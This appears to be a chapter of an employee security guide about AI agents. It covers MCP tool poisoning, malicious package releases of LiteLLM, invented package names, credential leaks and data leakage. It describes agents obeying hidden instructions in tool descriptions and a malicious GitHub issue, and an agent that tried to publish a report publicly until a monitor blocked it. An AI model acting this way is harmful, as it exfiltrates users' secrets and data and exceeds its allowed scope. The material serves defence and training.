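Tool descriptions are part of the agent's context, so an attacker who runs an MCP server can add instructions to them. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

At Dana's company, a colleague might connect a free currency converter. The tool's description includes instructions for converting an amount and, further down, a requirement to include the supplier's bank details in every request. The colleague doesn't see this requirement because the settings screen shows only the tool's name and a short summary. When Dana's agent next converts an invoice from euros, it sends the bank details to the operator of the tool's server and gets the correct amount back.

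*MCPTox* (2025) explains that the agent complies because it mistakes the malicious instruction for a required step in using the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that attackers can hide the instruction with invisible characters, or label their tool as preferred or more secure so that the model picks it over a legitimate one.

A poisoned tool description can affect every task for which the harness loads it, whereas a hostile email matters only when the agent opens it. The description also influences the model before any tool has run, so a filter that scans only tool results would miss it. *MCPTox* found that injections written for tool results worked much less well when moved into tool descriptions. A company therefore cannot estimate its exposure to poisoned tools from tests with hostile emails and web pages.

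A tool's operator can change its description later, so reading it once is not enough. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes an example from the security company Invariant Labs in which someone altered a tool that supplied a fact of the day. The altered tool still appeared to deliver trivia, but it also sent the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number.

### A trusted component that turns malicious: LiteLLM

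Attackers use the same delay with skills. According to TechRadar, the security company Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. An employee who reviewed such a skill on the day they installed it would have found nothing wrong.

Attackers can take over a software package that thousands of companies already use. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program work with models from different developers, and many agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when it built new releases. A malicious copy of Trivy exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

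Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) supply most of the timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Attackers redirect Trivy's version labels to a malicious release |
| 24 March, 10:39 | They upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8, whose malware runs whenever Python starts |
| 11:48 | Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware |
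| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public warning with automated comments and use maintainers' accounts to close it |
| 13:38 | PyPI blocks further downloads |
| 15:27 | The malicious versions disappear from PyPI permanently |

The malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't contained a bug. It kept starting new copies of itself until a FutureSearch employee's computer ran out of memory, and he went looking for the cause. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that none of the company's users were affected.

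PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine. Integrity360's times imply nearly three hours, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI is the better source because it runs the registry, and 40 minutes is hard to reconcile with a discovery more than an hour after the first upload.

In that time, the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. PyPI explains that attackers use such credentials to compromise other packages, which is how the theft from Trivy's users led to the attack on LiteLLM.

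The best-known victim is Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI developers. The company confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Hackers claim to have stolen 4TB of data, as Hackread reported in *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* (2026), but Mercor has not confirmed that amount. Nobody has published a reliable total for the damage, and it cannot be worked out from the number of downloads, because a single company's build system may account for hundreds.

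In a similar attack on 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's package for building agents, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that the malware ran every time Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody used the framework. The next day, it was still unknown how the attackers had gained publishing access.

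### Package names that a model invents

Models sometimes write code that calls for a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the developer looks for the right name. But an attacker can get there first, an attack that researchers call slopsquatting:

1. The attacker puts many programming questions to a model and collects the invented names.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of them. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.
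3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The developer, or a coding agent, installs the package, and the malicious code runs.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and extracted the package names from the 199,840 answers. In November he checked the doubtful names against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods in each. He counted a name as invented only if no such package had existed when the model wrote it.

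| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. In an earlier study with the same questions, the rate averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models from 2024 and 21.7% for open-source models. The leading commercial models have improved little since then, and DeepSeek's open model has caught up with them.

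All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one can reach users of several companies' models. About half of these names differ from a real package's name by one character, and a hurried reader would probably accept them.

Attackers seem to have rarely exploited invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, while researchers may have registered others to protect people. Churilov had also accidentally exposed his list of shared names for those six months, and found no sign that this led to more registrations. However, the models suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

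These rates may not apply to a current coding agent. Newer models have come out since April, and the study excluded agents that can look up a package before suggesting it. The agent also needs to check more than whether the name exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of their package suggestions as invented or suspicious. About half of those names existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or packages with suspicious details. An automated classifier made that judgement, so some may be harmless.

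### What the common defences stop and miss

**Approved lists.** An approved list names the components that staff may install, so it stops the free invoice skill and almost every invented package. It does not stop an approved component that later turns malicious, and companies often approve components like LiteLLM and Microsoft's framework. A harmless component can also be too powerful for its job. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills had at least one configuration that would carry out a malicious action.

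**Pinning** a component means installing one exact version and ignoring newer ones until someone changes the setting. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned and fetched the latest version automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image escaped the March attack because the packages in that image were pinned.

Pinning protects a project only if the pin identifies the file's contents. Trivy's attackers moved the version labels, so a project that had pinned a label could still receive the malicious release. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which records a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, for each package. A company cannot pin software that runs on someone else's server. For remote MCP servers, OWASP recommends saving the tool descriptions and comparing them with later versions. This reveals changes to a tool's description, but not changes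 to its behaviour if the description stays the same.

Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to update the pins. PyPI suggests waiting, for example three days, before accepting any new release, with exceptions for urgent fixes. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and Microsoft's framework in November, because PyPI blocked them within about a day. It would not help against a skill whose malicious code nobody notices for months.

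**Signatures.** A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM's two incidents show the limits of this. In March, the attackers bypassed the official release system and uploaded directly to PyPI, which a check of each release's origin can detect if the project publishes the necessary records. LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October this process "built, signed and published" another malicious version, so the malware had a valid signature. The systems that verify publishers can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described one in October.

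**Sandboxes.** A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. If Dana's invoice skill had run in one, the helper program would not have found the passwords on her computer. But a sandbox cannot protect the systems an agent needs for its work. An agent that drafts payments needs access to the payment system, and malicious instructions can misuse that access from inside the sandbox. The malware in Microsoft's framework also requested new access tokens from the cloud platform, so a sandbox there would need to limit which tokens programs inside it can request.

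### Deciding what to install

The first decision is whether to install anything, and often the answer is no. Dana's approved agent may already be able to read a scanned invoice, or a colleague who builds agents could write a short skill in an hour. If she needs something from outside, she should request it rather than install it herself, and explain what task it is for, so the reviewer can judge whether the access it requires is reasonable.

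The safest way to get a tool is usually through a link on the supplier's own website, because a familiar name in a marketplace is weak evidence that the tool is genuine. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that an attacker had published a fake extension for Anthropic's coding agent in the marketplace of Cursor, a popular code editor. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it.

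Someone other than the person who wants the component should review it. For most skills and MCP servers this means an agent builder who can read code, with the security team involved if the component will handle money, personal data or credentials. The reviewer should:

- read the complete instructions and tool descriptions, with a tool that reveals invisible characters;
- read any code, and find out what else the component downloads;
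- run it in a sandbox with fake credentials, bearing in mind that malicious code may stay dormant;
- give it only the access that the task needs;
- record the exact version, and who will review the next one.

If the reviewer rejects a skill, the company should block its content as well as its name, because attackers republish the same skill under other names.

Coding agents create a harder case because they may propose an unfamiliar package mid-task, when the developer wants to carry on. The developer should refuse the installation until someone has checked the package. OWASP recommends looking at its download count, creation date and maintainer's history, and treating a package less than 30 days old with suspicion. The developer should also look for the package in the official documentation of the product it is meant to work with. Asking a second model is a poor check, since five models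 from four developers invented the same 104 package names. An agent that can install packages without asking needs a technical block on anything outside the approved list.

If a malicious component has already run, deleting it is not enough, because the attacker may have copied every credential on the machine within seconds. As with a suspected injection, the employee should stop the agent, leave the files in place and report the incident. LiteLLM told affected users to treat all credentials on the machine as stolen and replace them.

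## How passwords, keys and tokens leak through agents

Malicious packages steal credentials, but credentials can also leak when a person or an agent puts them where others can read them. Security staff call any credential that must stay private a "secret".

### The credentials an agent meets

Besides the credentials for the systems it works in, an agent often comes across others that it doesn't need.

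| Credential | What it is | Where Dana's agent might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person types to sign in | An old email or a shared spreadsheet |
| API key | A long string that identifies a program to a service, often with no expiry date | The settings of the payment tool |
| OAuth token | A string that a service issues once a user has agreed to let an application act for them | The agent's connection to Dana's mailbox |
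| Cloud role | A set of permissions that a program can take on, for which the cloud platform issues temporary keys | The server that runs the agent |
| Session cookie | A string that a website stores in the browser to keep the user signed in | Dana's browser, if the agent works through it |

Many companies require a second factor at sign-in, such as a code from a phone. A stolen token gets around it because of the order in which the checks happen. When Dana connects the agent to her mailbox:

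1. The mail service asks for her password and a code from her phone.
2. Dana agrees to let the agent read her mail.
3. The service gives the agent's software an access token, which might last an hour, and a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens.
4. The software sends the access token with every request, and the service checks only the token.

Anyone who copies the access token can start at step 4, because the service checks the password and the code only at step 1. Existing tokens may still work even after Dana changes her password.

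*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls such credentials bearer secrets, because whoever holds one can use it from any machine. A service can instead tie a token to a second key that never leaves the computer's secure hardware, so a copied token is useless by itself. Most agent tools have much weaker protection. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or similar long-lived tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

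### Secrets in prompts and files

Suppose the agent can't sign in to a supplier's website, so Dana pastes the password into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where the password can go next. It passes from the context into the conversation history and the product's logs. The agent may also save it in its notes, write it into a script or repeat it in an error message. Dana cannot know how many copies exist, and an attacker could use an injected instruction to retrieve one months later.

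A safer design keeps credentials in a vault, a protected store that the model cannot read. The model names the connection to use, and separate software adds the credential to the request. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on a vault that their own company sells. Code in the agent's sandbox could use a GitHub account through the vault but could not find the credential. The vault also did not send the credential to any of the other sites they tried.

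This was a small test by the vendor. Even with a vault, an attacker who cannot read the payment key can still trick the agent into using it. On the researchers' own 25-point risk scale, the vault lowered the score for a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too much access only from 20 to 15.

Agents also find secrets without anyone pasting them. Programs often read their keys from a configuration file or an environment file, usually named .env, and a coding agent opens these files to learn how a project works. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded what coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to the model developers. When asked to help set up a project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. No criminal received the secrets, but each one was now in another company's systems.

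*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed production passwords and personnel-system tokens over ten sessions. The assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files. When it could not find one, it collected the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start.

According to OWASP, listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of the repository but doesn't stop an agent from reading it from the disk, though developers may assume it does. The file also needs to be on the AI tool's own exclusion list, and secrets are safer outside the project folder.

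### Secrets in generated code

An agent that has seen a key may write it into a script to make the script work. If the developer then commits the script (saves it to the project's shared history), everyone with access to the repository can read the key.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found 107 with credentials written directly into their files. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development. This does not show that AI tools make the mistake more often than people do, which would require the same figure for skills without the fault.

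Permission prompts can cause a similar leak. When a user of Claude Code chooses "allow always" for a command, the software saves the exact command, including any key in it, in a settings file in the project folder. A developer who publishes the project as an npm package may publish the settings file with it. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. In 30 of those, the file contained credentials, including some for publishing on npm, which an attacker could use to release malicious versions.

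### Secrets in logs and transcripts

Developers often make a program print values such as tokens while they test it, and some forget to remove the print statements. Usually only the person running ordinary software sees this output. When an agent runs the program, its harness copies the output into the context, so the token becomes part of the transcript and the agent can repeat it to anyone who asks.

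Chen and colleagues found that this was the most common fault in skills. Of the 1,371 faults they attributed to carelessness, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed information through printed output and similar channels. They also ran suspicious skills with fake credentials. Of the 437 skills they classed as careless, 237 behaved normally in ordinary use but exposed a credential when they read a web page or file containing an injected instruction.

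Some agents post secrets in public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. The scan only matched patterns, so some of the strings may have been fake or expired keys.

### An agent with its user's full access

An agent signed in with its user's full account makes all these leaks worse. It can open any file where the user has stored a password, and a thief who copies its token can reach everything the user can.

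An attacker can exploit an agent's token without stealing it. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, followed its instructions, and copied the contents of private repositories into a public proposal for a code change. It could do this because its single token gave it access to every repository its user could access. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the attacker from reaching the private ones.

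Shared sign-ins also make incidents harder to investigate. If Dana and her agent use the same account, the accounting system records the actions of both under her name, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of them changed a supplier's bank details.

### How many secrets are exposed

The largest recent count of exposed secrets is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub and sells tools that find such secrets.

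| What GitGuardian measured in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| New secrets in public commits | 28.65 million, up 34% in a year |
| Secrets for AI services | 1,275,105, up 81% |
| Different secrets in MCP configuration files | 24,008 |
| Those that worked when GitGuardian tested them | 2,117 (8.8%) |
| Public repositories with at least one secret | 5.6% |
| Companies' internal repositories with at least one secret | 32.2% |

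Secrets end up in configuration files partly because the setup guides for popular MCP servers give examples with the key written directly in the file. The 91% of these secrets that GitGuardian did not confirm as working are not all harmless, because many kinds of credential cannot be tested automatically.

GitGuardian found that 28% of credential leak incidents inside companies happened entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. Office agents search these places, so an agent can pull a password that a colleague posted in a chat two years ago into its context.

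The figures on AI-written code are harder to interpret. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. But it also reports a monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and a yearly average cannot be higher than the worst month. The monthly trend is more useful. The rate fell from that peak in August to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as for people working without AI. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as others, which could explain much of the gap. Developers need to check AI-written code for secrets, but the 2025 data do not show that current agents commit secrets more often than people do.

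### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so one break-in at Drift could give an attacker access to the systems of hundreds of companies.

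Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and published the findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Google, which owns Mandiant, gave its own account in Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Together they give this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker enters Salesloft's GitHub account, downloads code and adds a guest user |
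| Afterwards | The attacker enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8–18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen |
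| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, and brings it back on 16 September |

Inside GitHub, the attacker used Salesloft's personal access tokens, which work much like API keys, to search for more secrets. Salesloft does not explain how the attacker first got in.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of the attack on its Salesforce data. The attacker signed in with Drift's stolen credential on 12 August and spent several days studying how the company stored its records. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

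The attacker mainly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw the attacker search the stolen data for passwords and keys to the cloud services Amazon Web Services and Snowflake. People had pasted such secrets into support requests to get help faster. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). The number of companies that lost data probably lies between these two figures.

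Revoking the OAuth tokens on 20 August cut off the Salesforce connections, but the attacker had already finished exporting data. Cloudflare did not learn of the breach until 23 August. Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Those customers had to find and revoke each key themselves in the other service.

The attacker used the tokens directly, without needing to trick the chatbot, so nobody watching Drift's conversations would have noticed the attack. But staff could control how much Salesforce data Drift could read and what they pasted into support cases.

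Other suppliers hold similar collections of keys. In October 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a breach at a coding-agent service may have exposed its users' API keys for all three companies' models.

### A shared key and a short-lived token compared

Suppose Dana's agent uses an API key for the company's finance systems that a colleague created two years ago. The month-end report and the stock system use the same key. Now suppose instead that the accounting system issues a token to the agent alone at the start of each task. In both cases, the credential leaks on a Monday morning, just after the agent starts work, and the security team finds out three weeks later.

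| | Shared, long-lived key | Short-lived, narrowly scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reachable | Accounting, payments and payroll | Accounting only: read open invoices and draft payments to bank accounts on file |
| Hours usable | 504 (three weeks), and longer if nobody notices | 1 |
| Steps to revoke | Cancel the key, which stops all three programs; issue new keys; update and test each program | Stop the agent from requesting new tokens; the leaked one has already expired |

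Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, reported that attackers used a stolen key for three weeks at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They spent an average of about $1,200 an hour, so a key that expired after one hour might have limited the loss to roughly that amount.

A fast attacker can steal data before a short-lived token expires. The theft of Cloudflare's support cases took about three minutes, so a one-hour token would have given the attacker enough time. Narrower access would have helped more. If a chatbot only needs to open new support cases, its token should not be able to read old ones. A short-lived access token also gives little protection if the thief gets the refresh token too, and The Hacker News reported that the Drift attacker stole both.

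Administrators can also limit which internet addresses a token works from. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have blocked the attacker.

Short-lived tokens take more work to set up because the software that requests them needs its own credential, which builders have to keep where the model can't access it. Dana cannot build such a system, but she can choose read-only access over full access when a connection allows either.

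### What to do when a secret leaks

If Dana pastes the payment key into a chat by mistake and then deletes the message, other copies may remain in the logs, the agent's notes and any script the agent wrote. Deleting a key from code also leaves copies, because the repository keeps earlier versions and other people may have copied the project. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from their skills remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Published npm packages are permanent, as Lakera points out, so a key in one stays exposed even if a later version omits it.

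Deleting the exposed copy of a key does not stop the key from working. GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked and worked in 2022, and over 64% of them still worked in January 2026. Companies leave leaked keys active partly because they fear breaking the programs that depend on them. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes a search of 10 million popular websites that found 1,748 working keys. After the researchers alerted those responsible, only about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks.

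If a leaked key isn't revoked, attackers can use it to steal more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack in which a leaked LiteLLM master key still worked because nobody had revoked it. The attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens, take over a release process and publish a malicious release on PyPI that steals credentials.

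Dana and her colleagues should therefore respond in this order:

1. **Report.** Dana tells the security team which credential leaked, what it opens, where it appeared and when. She does not repeat the credential in the report, and she leaves the message in place until the team has recorded it.
2. **Revoke.** Whoever controls the credential cancels it in the service that issued it. Dana can do this herself if she created the key and nothing else uses it. If a password leaked, the administrator should also end open sessions and cancel existing tokens.
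3. **Replace.** An administrator or builder issues a new credential, preferably with less access and a shorter life, and stores it in a vault. Nobody sends it through chat or email.
4. **Check use.** The security team searches the service's logs from the moment of exposure to the moment of revocation. It looks for sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses, large exports, and new users or keys.

The administrator revokes a leaked key before replacing it because a new key does not cancel the old one, and a team whose programs are running again may never cancel it. Revoking a shared key first interrupts other people's work, but if the key gives access to payments, going a few hours without the month-end report is usually less harmful than leaving the key active. If an interruption would be dangerous, the administrator can switch the programs to a new key first and set a fixed time that day to cancel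 the old one.

After the last step, the team may need to repeat the first. The intruder may have created another way in that still works after the original key is revoked, like the guest user in Salesloft's GitHub account. If the intruder copied any data, the team should search it for other secrets and revoke those too, as Cloudflare did with its 104 tokens. A log with nothing suspicious in it is only partly reassuring, because attackers sometimes delete their traces.

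## How confidential data leaves through ordinary use of agents

Attackers can use hidden instructions or a stolen key to take data from an agent, but a company can also lose data through ordinary work with agents. This happens in four main ways.

| How the data leaves | What it might look like at Dana's company | Who can usually prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff put it into an unapproved or personal account | Dana uploads the supplier file to a free chatbot | Dana, and whoever decides which tools she gets |
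| An agent retrieves files its user can open but should not be able to | Dana asks about a supplier, and the agent quotes a list of planned redundancies | Administrators and the files' owners |
| An agent sends or publishes its output to the wrong place | The agent posts a payment report where suppliers can read it | Builders, and Dana if she sees a permission prompt |
| A supplier keeps the data or trains on it | The operator of a scanning tool stores every invoice under terms nobody read | Administrators and purchasing staff |

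### Work data in personal accounts

When Dana uses a personal AI account for work, her employer has no contract with the supplier that covers what she uploads. The employer cannot see what she sent, limit how long the supplier keeps it, or delete it. The security company Harmonic warns that work data can stay in a personal chat history after the employee leaves, according to Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work*.

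Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic sampled a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files across 300 AI tools from April to June 2025. It found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. Files are probably riskier because people upload them whole. Dana might need only one column of a spreadsheet, but the supplier receives every column.

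Another security company, LayerX, found that 47.11% of AI conversations at work ran under personal identities, according to PPC Land's *nearly half of enterprise ai runs on personal accounts study finds*. Of the conversations under a corporate email login, 14.39% ran on a personal licence, which may let the supplier train its models on the data. Employees who sign in with a work address may reasonably believe they are using a company account, so training should explain how to tell whether they are.

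The amount of sensitive data that employees upload to AI models seems to be growing. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported a 93% increase in attempted uploads. But more people use AI each year, so the total could double without anyone becoming more careless.

The resulting harm is harder to estimate. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of it. Those organisations may also have had weaker security in general, so shadow AI may not account for the whole difference.

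### Where the 63% figure comes from

According to an often-repeated statistic, 63% of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts. The figure appears in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, which summarises a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for AI agents. The article cites no survey, sample size or survey question for the figure, and its origin remains unknown.

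Another number in the same passage is a reason to treat the 63% with caution. The article says the average company has 1,200 unofficial AI applications. Varonis (2025), a data security company, also reports 1,200 per company, but for unofficial apps of every kind, with AI tools as only one part. If the article's number came from Varonis, a count of all unofficial apps was misreported as a count of AI apps, and the 63% could have been misreported in a similar way.

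Better-documented surveys give somewhat lower figures, as reported in Dataconomy's *57 percent of employees expose sensitive data to genai* (2025), SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey*, and an article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

| Survey | Whom it asked | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELUS Digital, reported by Dataconomy | 1,000 employees of large US companies | Entering confidential information into AI tools | 57% |
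| Anagram, reported by SecurityInfoWatch | 500 full-time US employees | Pasting sensitive data into language models | 58% |
| *Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report*, reported by ASIS International | AI users | Sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without the employer's knowledge | 43% |

So 63% is not absurd, but a course that needs a number should use one of these surveys' figures and name the survey. None of the three measures quite what the 63% figure is said to measure, because none has a question specifically about pasting data into personal accounts. They also count someone who pasted a client's name once the same as someone who uploads files every day. Anagram sells security training, so it benefits from alarming results.

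### What 27 infrastructure operators described

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked directly what happened inside the organisation after someone noticed a leak, which surveys cannot show. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and AI work.

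Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One estimated that 80% or 90% of people used it. Administrators with special access rights also used it, and one participant had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

The incidents mostly involved staff uploading documents to public chatbots such as ChatGPT. The uploads included engineering drawings, spreadsheets, submissions to regulators and internal surveys. At one organisation, someone shared code that contained personal information, which counted as a privacy breach. Another organisation's data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material in outgoing traffic, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Someone has to check each alert, even though not every alert is a leak.

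No participant reported a catastrophe, and several considered the incidents minor because they involved no customer data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think these participants underestimate the danger, and their argument is good when the data concerns infrastructure. A drawing of a pumping station contains no personal data, but it could help someone damage the station.

Participants blamed lack of awareness much more than bad intent. They said employees often did not know what counted as sensitive when they used an AI tool, or which tools the organisation had approved. One participant said the staff involved "were just asking questions". Many of the organisations ran compulsory courses on generative AI and data handling, but these rarely mentioned shadow AI.

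This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The researchers heard from managers, not from the employees who had uploaded the files, and employees who are caught have a reason to claim ignorance. Monitoring also tends to catch people who use a company computer openly and miss those who use their own phones to avoid it. In the Anagram survey, 45% of employees said they had used banned AI tools at work, and 40% said they would knowingly break company policy to finish a task faster.

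These findings are compatible. Dana may know that her employer has banned a chatbot and still not realise that a supplier's price list is confidential. Training can teach her to recognise confidential data, but more training is unlikely to help much if she breaks the rule because the approved tool is too slow.

The study is also limited for a company that uses agents, because participants knew of no unapproved agents and described only people using chat tools. Employees may have started using unapproved agents since April, or managers may not have been able to see those already in use. An unapproved agent could leak much more than a chatbot, because an employee can give it a whole folder instead of choosing each file.

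### Files the user could open but should not be able to

An approved agent with a proper contract can still show people information they should not see. Over the years, employees gain access to confidential files because staff share folders with the whole company instead of listing names, and because people who change roles keep their old access. Few employees used to come across these files because they did not know where to look. An agent searches everything its user can open, so a question about Northway's prices might turn up a redundancy plan that mentions Northway.

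The access controls work as configured in such a case, so they trigger no alert. One participant in the Australian study warned that AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

The National Law Review's *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* carries a Varonis announcement that 99% of the organisations it examined had sensitive data unnecessarily exposed to AI tools. "Exposed" here means that a tool could reach the data, whether or not anyone saw it. Varonis sells software to fix the problem, and an organisation may be counted because of a single badly shared file. The figure still suggests that an administrator who looks for such files will almost certainly find some.

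Administrators should check who can open which files before they connect an agent to shared storage. They can start with folders open to the whole company and with personnel, legal and salary files, and ask each owner who still needs access. Dana can reduce the risk by naming the folder she wants searched. If the agent shows her something she should not see, she should not copy or forward it. She should tell the security team what she asked, because a colleague's agent can probably find the same file.

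### Output sent to the wrong place

An agent can also handle data correctly and then deliver it to the wrong audience. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude, working as an agent, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check in auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

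There was no attacker or hidden instruction. The agent probably chose a public site as another way to make the report available. A human colleague would know that the internal drive also kept the report private, but the user may never have told the agent this. Anthropic does not say how sensitive the report was.

The company has since given the check explicit rules about where data may go. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same action can be routine in one place and a leak in another. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check still missed 7% of harmful actions after Anthropic had improved it. Apollo had designed those actions to defeat the check, so the figure does not measure how often it would miss an honest mistake.

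Employees can prevent some of these errors when they set the task. Dana could write, "Save the report in the finance folder. If that fails, stop and tell me." If she sees a permission prompt for a message or an upload, she should check what the agent is sending and who can read it at the destination. A channel called "Northway project" might include Northway's own staff.

Builders can do more by leaving out connections the task does not require. An agent that prepares internal reports does not need a tool that publishes to the internet.

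### What suppliers keep and train on

Anything an agent reads normally goes to the company that runs its model, and some of it may also go to the operators of its tools. Each of these suppliers has its own terms.

**Retention** is how long the supplier keeps the data. Any stored copy can leak later. Varonis cites an unsecured database at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that exposed a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

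**Training** means the AI supplier uses customers' text to improve its models. The AI supplier can delete a stored file, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from that file, and models occasionally repeat passages from their training data. A particular price list is unlikely to reappear, but the company has still lost control of it and may have broken a promise to one of its own suppliers.

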